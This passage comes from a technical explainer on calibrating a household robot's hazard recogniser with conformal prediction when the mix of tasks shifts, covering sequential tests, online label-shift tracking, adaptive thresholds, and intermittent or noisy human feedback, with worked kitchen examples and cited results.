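where y is the true type and the sum runs over all types k. The test multiplies the ratios together as the episodes arrive. If the original model's probabilities are right, each ratio averages one, and the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20. The developers can therefore stop and accept the correction as soon as it does.

Suppose the recogniser logs a kitchen scene as harmless but it contains a poison. The ratio is 4 / 0.69, or about 5.8, which is strong evidence for the correction. A harmless scene logged correctly gives 0.571 / 0.69, or about 0.83, which is weak evidence against it. If 40% of scenes contain a poison and label shift holds, the test would take about 17 labelled episodes.

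However, the same test would confirm the correction even sooner with the unfamiliar bottles, after about 11 episodes. More poisons would look harmless, and each of these is strong evidence for the correction. The test compares the corrected model only with the uncorrected one, so it can show that poisons have become more common without showing that they still look the same. Choi likewise warns that a positive result supports the correction but does not prove it exactly right.

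In his simulations, which predicted numbers instead of types, the test's false alarm rate was 3.25% over 200 observations, within the 5% limit. The test detected a true shift within 50 observations in 96.3% of trials, compared with 99.3% for a standard test that fixes the sample size in advance. But the test is only guaranteed to keep false alarms within the limit if the model's probabilities are accurate. The false alarm rate rose to 36% when the true variance was twice what the model assumed, and to 91% when it was four times as large. Developers should therefore calibrate the recogniser's probabilities before using this test.

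Two papers from 2026 present related tests. *Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* uses two boundaries, so evidence can accumulate against a correction as well as for it. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* combines labelled and unlabelled batches, and its limit on false alarms does not depend on the predictions' accuracy.

### Types missing from the calibration data

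An unseen type is the most severe violation, because it has neither a class ratio nor calibration scores. Suppose 5% of scenes in a home contain a gas leak. The recogniser has no label for gas leaks, so it misses all of them. Even if it keeps a 10% miss rate for everything else, the overall miss rate is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.10, or 14.5%. A gas leak may also be invisible in images, so neither the predicted types nor a comparison of images would reveal it. The robot would need a gas sensor, or someone would have to report the leak.

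Developers could add a type called "other hazard" and calibrate it on a varied collection of unusual hazards. This would let the robot signal uncertainty, much like KnowNo's option for a plan that is not listed. But the threshold is reliable only if the next unusual hazard resembles those in the collection, which is not guaranteed.

Labelling scenes from the home can at least put an upper bound on how common unseen types are. If 299 randomly chosen scenes contain none, the developers can conclude with 95% confidence that unseen types make up less than 1% of scenes in that home. A hazard that occurs once a year could still be missing from the sample.

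### Between label shift and unrestricted change

If developers can justify a limit ε on how much changes in behaviour can raise any type's miss rate at any threshold, they can calibrate each type to a miss rate of α − ε. The miss rate in the home will then be at most α. With α = 10% and ε = 5%, the poison threshold in the kitchen rises from 2.51 to 3.27.

This works only for small changes. The unfamiliar bottles raise the poison miss rate by up to 21 percentage points, depending on the threshold. With a limit that large, the robot would have to include poison in every set to guarantee a miss rate of at most 10%. Developers can't get the limit from unlabelled data either. Han and colleagues cite a 2026 preprint in which Siahkali and co-authors prove coverage bounds for a limited change within each type, but developers would still need to know how large the change could be.

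*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) reduces the uncertainty by using something the robot can observe. It studies motion planning among moving obstacles, where the distribution of movements depends on a quantity such as traffic density. A generative model produces synthetic calibration data for the current density, and the threshold includes a margin for the difference between synthetic and real data. In simulation, a planner calibrated on one fixed environment had more safety violations than this method. A household robot might use the light level in a similar way, but it can't observe every relevant change, and the paper does not test household tasks.

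Sensitivity analysis over several possible mixes does not solve this problem. *Conformal Bayes under Continuous Label Shift* calibrates for a family of label shifts, with wider prediction sets as a result. But behaviour within a type is fixed in every one of those shifts, so enlarging the family cannot account for changes in that behaviour.

A joint-shift model allows both the mix and the inputs within each type to change, but only in a particular way. Choi (2026), in *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift*, tested a model that Maity and co-authors introduced in 2023. The weight for an episode of type k with input x is proportional to

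exp(a_k + b_k · T(x)),

where T(x) is a feature of the input, such as the brightness of an image. If every b_k is zero, the weight depends only on the type, which is label shift. If a_k and b_k are the same for all types, it depends only on the input, which is covariate shift. Otherwise, the model can represent a home where poisons are more common and also tend to appear in darker images.

The method chooses the values that best reproduce the distribution of unlabelled inputs in the new environment. But different values can sometimes produce the same distribution, and then even unlimited unlabelled data isn't enough to determine which values are correct. The model also cannot represent every change. For example, reweighting the calibration data can make dark bottles more common, but it can't add a bottle that never appeared in that data.

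Choi compared weighting alone with weighting plus an adjustment to the model's probabilities. In a synthetic test where the model of the shift was correct and the inputs were informative, the adjustment made prediction intervals about 30% shorter, with coverage near the target. In other synthetic tests, including classification, it greatly reduced coverage, and it brought no consistent benefit on real data. Choi regards deciding when to use the adjustment as an unsolved problem if there are no labels from the new environment. For a hazard recogniser, an audit seems a safer use of the effort.

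### Failure detectors on physical robots

The closest evidence from physical robots concerns changes in appearance and wording. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) studied robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. A small detector uses the model's internal state to predict whether the current attempt will fail. Conformal prediction sets a threshold for each moment of the attempt, based on the predicted risk in successful calibration attempts.

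The tests by Rajaprakash and colleagues included clutter, new objects, different lighting, changed starting positions and reworded instructions, and the physical tests also included new tasks. The tests therefore mainly covered changes within types, though new tasks can also change the mix. The researchers did not vary the mix separately or correct for changes in it.

Their method adds deliberately altered attempts to the data, for example with extra objects on the table or a paraphrased instruction. They used these attempts to train the detector, calibrate its threshold, or both. The results table shows F1 scores averaged over nine threshold settings and 30 repetitions. F1 is high when the detector catches most failures and raises few false alarms. The models π0, π0-FAST and OpenVLA controlled the robots.

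| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, physical | π0-FAST, physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predicts failure | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Original data only | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| Altered data for calibration | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Altered data for training | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Altered data for both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Altered attempts improved the detector in all four settings, but most of the gain in F1 came from training on them. Changing only the calibration data made little difference, which suggests that a better threshold can't fully compensate for a detector that no longer separates failures from successes. The improvement alone also isn't enough reason to rely on a detector. In the physical test with π0, the best detector scored 0.58, well below the 0.73 for predicting failure every time, which would make a robot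 useless.

Rajaprakash and colleagues do not assume that altered and original attempts are exchangeable, and they measured how well the detector recognised failures, not whether it met a promised error rate. Their approach could still help a household robot if developers can predict the likely changes. For example, developers could photograph poisons in many kinds of bottles and under different lights before calibration. An audit in the home would then show whether the variety was sufficient.

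## Mixes that keep changing and feedback that arrives only sometimes

A correction that developers calculate at installation fits the home as it was that day, but the mix of tasks keeps changing. The family turns on heaters in winter, visitors leave medicines on the bedside table, a new baby brings new requests, and a new air fryer adds another hot surface. When only the mix changes, a single reweighted threshold needs updating, but separate thresholds for each type do not.

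Developers can keep re-estimating the task mix from unlabelled episodes, but the estimate always lags somewhat behind the home's current mix. They can instead adjust the threshold whenever the robot learns the correct answer. The robot gets this feedback mainly in scenes where it was already unsure, so the feedback is biased toward those scenes. Asking a few extra questions at random removes most of this bias.

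### How long a sliding window should be

The simplest way to track the mix is to apply the batch methods described earlier to only a window of the most recent episodes. A short window gives noisy estimates, while a long one is slow to reflect changes in the mix.

Suppose the share of poisons in the invented kitchen jumps from 10% to 40%, and the share of harmless scenes falls to match. When half of the window consists of new episodes, the estimated share of poisons averages 25%. The reweighted threshold is then about 1.32, below the 1.65 the home needs, and the miss rate is 14.2%. The table compares two window lengths, assuming the developers know the confusion matrix exactly.

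| Window | Standard deviation of the estimated poison share | Miss rate if the estimate is that much too low | Miss rate if it is that much too high | Extra misses while the window fills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 episodes | 9.8 points | 12.6% | 8.2% | 2 |
| 500 episodes | 3.1 points | 10.7% | 9.4% | 23 |

A robot that logs 25 scenes a day would replace all the scenes in the short window in two days and those in the long one in almost three weeks. The long window is better in a home that changes once a year, but in a home that changes every two weeks it would always include scenes from before the latest change.

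For gradual changes, we can calculate the best length. If the poison share rises by r per episode, the average over the last w episodes lags by about r·w/2, and the variance of the estimate is roughly 0.38/w. The mean squared error is smallest when

w³ = 0.76 / r².

If the share rises from 10% to 40% over 3,000 episodes, the best window is about 420 episodes. If it rises ten times as fast, the best window is about 90. But the developers don't know the rate r in advance, and it can change.

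### Online label-shift methods

In *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied classifiers that must adapt continuously without receiving any correct labels. One example is a model that distinguishes flu from hay fever, which have similar symptoms but peak in different seasons.

Their method uses the fact that even one unlabelled episode gives an unbiased estimate of the mix. In the kitchen, inverting the confusion matrix makes a scene logged as poison count as 1.46 poisons, a scene logged as heat as −0.08, and a scene logged as harmless as −0.06. None of these numbers is a possible share, but their average over the home's scenes is 0.40, the true share of poisons. After each episode, the algorithm uses the estimate to calculate which way to adjust the classifier's weights to reduce its expected error, and takes a small step in that direction. This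 is called online gradient descent.

The guarantee limits regret, which is the algorithm's average error minus that of the best single set of weights chosen with full knowledge of the future. Wu and colleagues proved that regret shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T over T episodes, so 100 times as many episodes lower the limit by a factor of ten.

They tested the method on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a mix that moved between 55% dogs and 55% cats, and on computer science papers in order of submission. The table gives classification errors. In the middle columns, the mix switched back and forth after the stated number of episodes.

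| Method | Gradual change | Switch every 100 | Switch every 1,000 | Switch every 10,000 | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Best fixed weights | 10.2% | 10.3% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 25.6% |
| Window of 100 | 10.2% | 12.2% | 8.9% | 8.5% | 30.1% |
| Window of 1,000 | 9.5% | 10.3% | 11.2% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Window of 10,000 | 9.5% | 10.3% | 10.3% | 10.8% | 25.9% |
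| Online gradient descent | 9.8% | 10.2% | 10.2% | 10.1% | 25.7% |

A window can work very well when the mix changes slowly relative to the window's length. It does worst when each phase of the mix lasts as long as the window, probably because the window then contains mostly old episodes for the first half of each phase. On the papers, a window of 100 did worse than no adaptation, perhaps because 100 papers are too few to estimate the shares of 23 categories. On the photographs, online gradient descent had the lowest error only when the mix switched every 100 episodes, and the difference was negligible. But it never did much worse than the best fixed weights, and Wu and colleagues recommend it for this reliability.

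The best fixed weights are a weak standard for a home that keeps changing. Suppose poisons make up 10% of a kitchen's mix in one phase and 40% in a second phase of equal length. A fixed threshold of 1.32 gives an average miss rate of 10%, but 5.7% in the first phase and 14.2% in the second. An algorithm could match this threshold without protecting the family any better when poisons are common.

In *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measure dynamic regret, which compares the algorithm with the best classifier for each moment. They also point out that the earlier proof for gradient descent assumes a convex error function, which is hard to justify because a classifier's top answer jumps from one type to another.

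Their bound on total dynamic regret grows with V^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where V is the total change in all the types' shares over time and T is the number of rounds. The renovation adds 0.6 to V, because two shares change by 0.3 each. The bound per round is proportional to (V/T)^(1/3), so it halves if the same renovation is spread over eight times as many rounds. If the mix keeps changing at the same pace forever, the per-round bound doesn't approach zero.

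The right step size depends on how fast the mix changes, which nobody knows. ATLAS, an algorithm by Bai and colleagues, runs several copies of gradient descent with different step sizes and gives more weight to those with lower estimated errors. It needs only nine copies for 10,000 rounds. On synthetic data with fast, irregular changes, its error was 4.0%, compared with 6.6% for a sliding window and 7.8% without adaptation. When the mix changed slowly, its error was 5.4%, compared with 5.3% for the window and 4.7% for a plain average over the whole history.

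Each round in this test supplied 100 unlabelled examples, which a robot logging 25 scenes a day would need four days to collect. With only one example per round, the error under fast changes rose to 5.6%. A version that groups past mixes into recurring patterns reduced it to 4.7%. Such grouping could help in a household where, say, most laundry and baking happens at weekends.

*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) develops a related approach for two types. It updates the estimated mix from the classifier's own confident predictions, which could be risky for a hazard recogniser. If the recogniser confidently mistakes bleach for juice, each mistake lowers its estimate of how common poisons are, making it even more likely to mistake the next bottle of bleach for something harmless.

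These methods are designed to classify accurately, and their regret bounds don't apply to coverage. Developers could use the tracked mix to update the class ratios in a reweighted threshold, but low classification error doesn't guarantee that the threshold will meet its target miss rate.

### Adjusting the threshold after each mistake

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, needs no estimate of the mix. It changes the tolerated miss rate after every episode:

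α_(t+1) = α_t + γ · (α − err_t).

Here α is the long-run target miss rate, γ is a step size, and err_t is one if the prediction set omitted the correct answer and zero otherwise. The robot then computes its next threshold from the calibration scores as usual, using α_(t+1) as the tolerated miss rate. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the tolerated rate by 4.5 percentage points, and a set that includes the correct answer raises it by 0.5 points. Lowering the rate enlarges the next prediction sets.

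Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, restate the guarantee: after T episodes, the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (T · γ).

With these settings and a starting value of α_1 = 0.10, the limit is 19 points after 100 episodes and 1.9 points after 1,000. This limit holds for any sequence of episodes, even if both the mix and the appearance of the bottles change.

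A simpler version, which Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, use, moves the threshold itself:

new threshold = old threshold + η · (err_t − α).

Adding up these changes shows that the number of misses in excess of the target always equals the total rise in the threshold divided by η. If the scores are bounded, the threshold can't move far outside their range, because it falls when it is above the highest score, where there are no misses, and rises when it is below the lowest, where every episode is a miss. The excess therefore stays below a fixed number, and its share of all episodes shrinks towards zero, which explains the guarantee. The scores in the running example have no upper limit, so the developers would first have to cap them, say at 5.

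By the same sum, the robot must make 0.65/η more misses than its target allows to raise the threshold from 1.00 to 1.65 after the renovation. With η = 0.1, this is six or seven extra misses, and the miss rate takes about 110 scenes to fall below 12%. With η = 0.02, it is about 32 extra misses, and the fall takes five times as long. However, larger steps make the miss rate noisier. Once the threshold has settled, the miss rate varies around the target by about two points with η = 0.1 and one point with η = 0.02. As with the sliding window, developers have to choose between noise and delay.

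A good long-run average can also hide a dangerous period. Suppose the robot misses 70 of 950 scenes in an ordinary kitchen, then 30 of the next 50 after someone pours drain cleaner into lemonade bottles. Its overall miss rate is exactly the guaranteed 10%, but the rate was 60% when the family most needed the robot to work. The guarantee would even allow the robot to ask about everything for nine days and act on wrong answers throughout the tenth. Like the guarantee for reweighting, it doesn't protect individual types.

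### What the robot learns when it asks

These update rules require the robot to find out after every episode whether its prediction set contained the correct answer. In practice, it finds out mainly when the set contains several answers and a person picks one. If the set for a scene with bleach contains only "none", nobody records the mistake.

In an invented example, the robot sees 1,000 scenes, asks about 440 of them and acts alone in the other 560. The correct answer is missing from its list in 100 scenes, 20 where it asks and 80 where it acts alone. The robot observes a miss rate of 20/440, or 4.5%, and concludes that it is too cautious. It lowers the threshold and asks fewer questions, so even more of its mistakes go unnoticed.

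Tu and Giesecke (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data*, proved that the observed data can't determine coverage in the rounds without feedback unless one assumes something about why the feedback is missing, so more feedback of the same kind doesn't help. Their long-run guarantee assumes that feedback is missing completely at random, which is plainly false for a robot that asks only when it is unsure.

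Their method also sets the threshold from the current outcomes of similar units, then corrects it when the target unit's own outcome arrives. In tests on financial, retail and electricity data, the similar units helped most when feedback from the target was scarce. A manufacturer with many robots might likewise use labelled scenes from comparable homes, but Tu and Giesecke proved that it is impossible to tell from the data how comparable the units are.

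### Updates from occasional feedback

Zhao and colleagues adapted the threshold rule to feedback that arrives with a known probability p_t. Their method, intermittent quantile tracking, leaves the threshold unchanged when there is no feedback. When feedback arrives, it makes the change

(γ_t / p_t) · (err_t − α).

If the robot gets an answer one time in five, each answer moves the threshold five times as far, so the average movement is the same as with full feedback. The probability of getting an answer may depend on the image and on past episodes, but it must be above zero. For a given image and history of past episodes, whether an answer arrives must not depend on whether the robot was wrong.

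For a constant step γ and scores between zero and B, their limit on the gap between the actual and target miss rates is

B/(γT) + 1/(pT),

where p is the lowest feedback probability. With B = 5, γ = 0.1 and 1,000 episodes, the limit is 5.1 points with full feedback, 7 points when p is 5%, and 15 points when p is 1%. Zhao and colleagues state this for every run, but it can only hold on average over the episodes that happen to get feedback. With enough bad luck, the robot would receive no answers at all and its threshold would never move.

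Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025), in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*, prove a guarantee for this average. Their method also uses prior knowledge of the scores, which a robot developer could take from the old calibration data. It adjusts the threshold in smaller steps where scores are common, because a small change there affects many prediction sets, and in larger steps where scores are rare. They tested it on locating devices in three buildings from radio signals, with feedback probabilities of 50%, 30% and 10%. Over 2,400 test points, the miss rate converged to the 10% target, while a Bayesian method without a coverage guarantee ended above it.

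Dividing by a small probability can make the threshold jump sharply. With p = 5% and γ = 0.1, a single observed miss would raise the kitchen threshold by 1.8, nearly three times the change that the renovation required. In tests on share prices where feedback arrived 10% of the time, Zhao and colleagues found that large steps produced very wide prediction intervals, while smaller steps kept the intervals narrow and coverage near the target.

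### Random check questions

If a robot never asks when its prediction set has one member, the probability of feedback in those scenes is zero, and the formula would require dividing by zero. Developers can solve this by having the robot ask anyway in a small, randomly chosen share of those scenes.

In the illustration with 1,000 scenes, checking 5% of the 560 scenes where the robot would act alone adds 28 questions, four of which reveal a miss on average. Each of these misses counts 20 times because the robot checks one such scene in 20, so the estimated number of misses averages 20 + 4 × 20 = 100, which is the true number. The estimated miss rate has a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points. Checking 20% of the scenes would reduce this to 1.8 points but add 112 questions instead of 28.

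The choice of which scenes to check has to be random. If a family corrects the robot only when someone notices a mistake, such as bleach in the lemonade glass, the feedback will overrepresent obvious errors and miss subtle ones. Developers can still check some scenes more often than others, as long as they record each scene's probability of being checked. For instance, the robot could check a random 30% of the scenes where it assigns at least 5% confidence to poison, and a random 2% of the rest.

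Check questions give little feedback on rare hazards. In the earlier home, where 2% of scenes contain a poison, suppose the robot acts alone in 30% of those scenes. With a 5% check rate, it would check one of these only about once in every 3,300 scenes. A separate threshold and a labelled audit are more useful for such hazards than waiting for a random check to find an example.

### Tests with a robot arm

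Zhao and colleagues used intermittent feedback to decide when a robot should ask its teacher for help. Their system, ConformalDAgger, predicts the teacher's next movement, puts an interval around the prediction, and asks when the interval becomes too wide. Afterwards, it retrains the robot on the teacher's corrections.

In simulation, a robot learned to carry a cup to a goal that the teacher later changed. With ConformalDAgger, the teacher intervened about 20% of the time before the change and about 60% right after it, compared with about 30% right after it for a system that measures disagreement between several models. The miss rate with ConformalDAgger peaked at 40% and settled at about 20%, while the other system's peaked at 100% and settled at about 40%. When only the robot's starting position changed, the two systems performed about the same.

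In the physical test, a robot arm with seven joints wiped a line off a whiteboard. It learned from 50 demonstrations with straight strokes, and then the teacher switched to a zigzag. The interface requested feedback at random 20% of the time. These requests work like check questions and keep p_t at or above 20%. The robot also asked for more help on its own than it did when the teacher's strokes stayed the same, and after retraining it made a clearer zigzag than two of the three comparison systems.

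These tests show that intermittent feedback can work on real hardware, but the teacher's preferences changed while the mix of tasks stayed the same. Requesting feedback at random 20% of the time may be acceptable in a laboratory but would soon annoy a family.

### When people give wrong answers

All of these methods treat the person's answer as correct. Xi and colleagues studied what happens when a fraction ε of the answers is replaced by random ones. With K possible answers, the long-run miss rate can then fall below its target by about

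ε/(1−ε) · (1 − α − average set size / K).

If 5% of a family's answers are random and the average prediction set contains 1.5 of the three hazard types, coverage shifts by 0.053 × (0.90 − 0.50), or about two percentage points, so random errors make this robot more cautious than necessary. The effect can be large when there are many types. On ImageNet, with 15% random labels, coverage was 8.4 points off its target and the average set contained 171 answers. A correction that uses the known noise rate reduced the gap to 0.2 points and the average set to 13 answers.

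However, people in a kitchen rarely make mistakes at random. Someone who is tired of questions may answer "no hazard" every time, and the robot then counts a missed poison as a success whenever its prediction set contains "none". Its threshold falls, and it asks fewer questions. The correction by Xi and colleagues would not fix this, because it assumes that wrong answers are spread evenly over all types.
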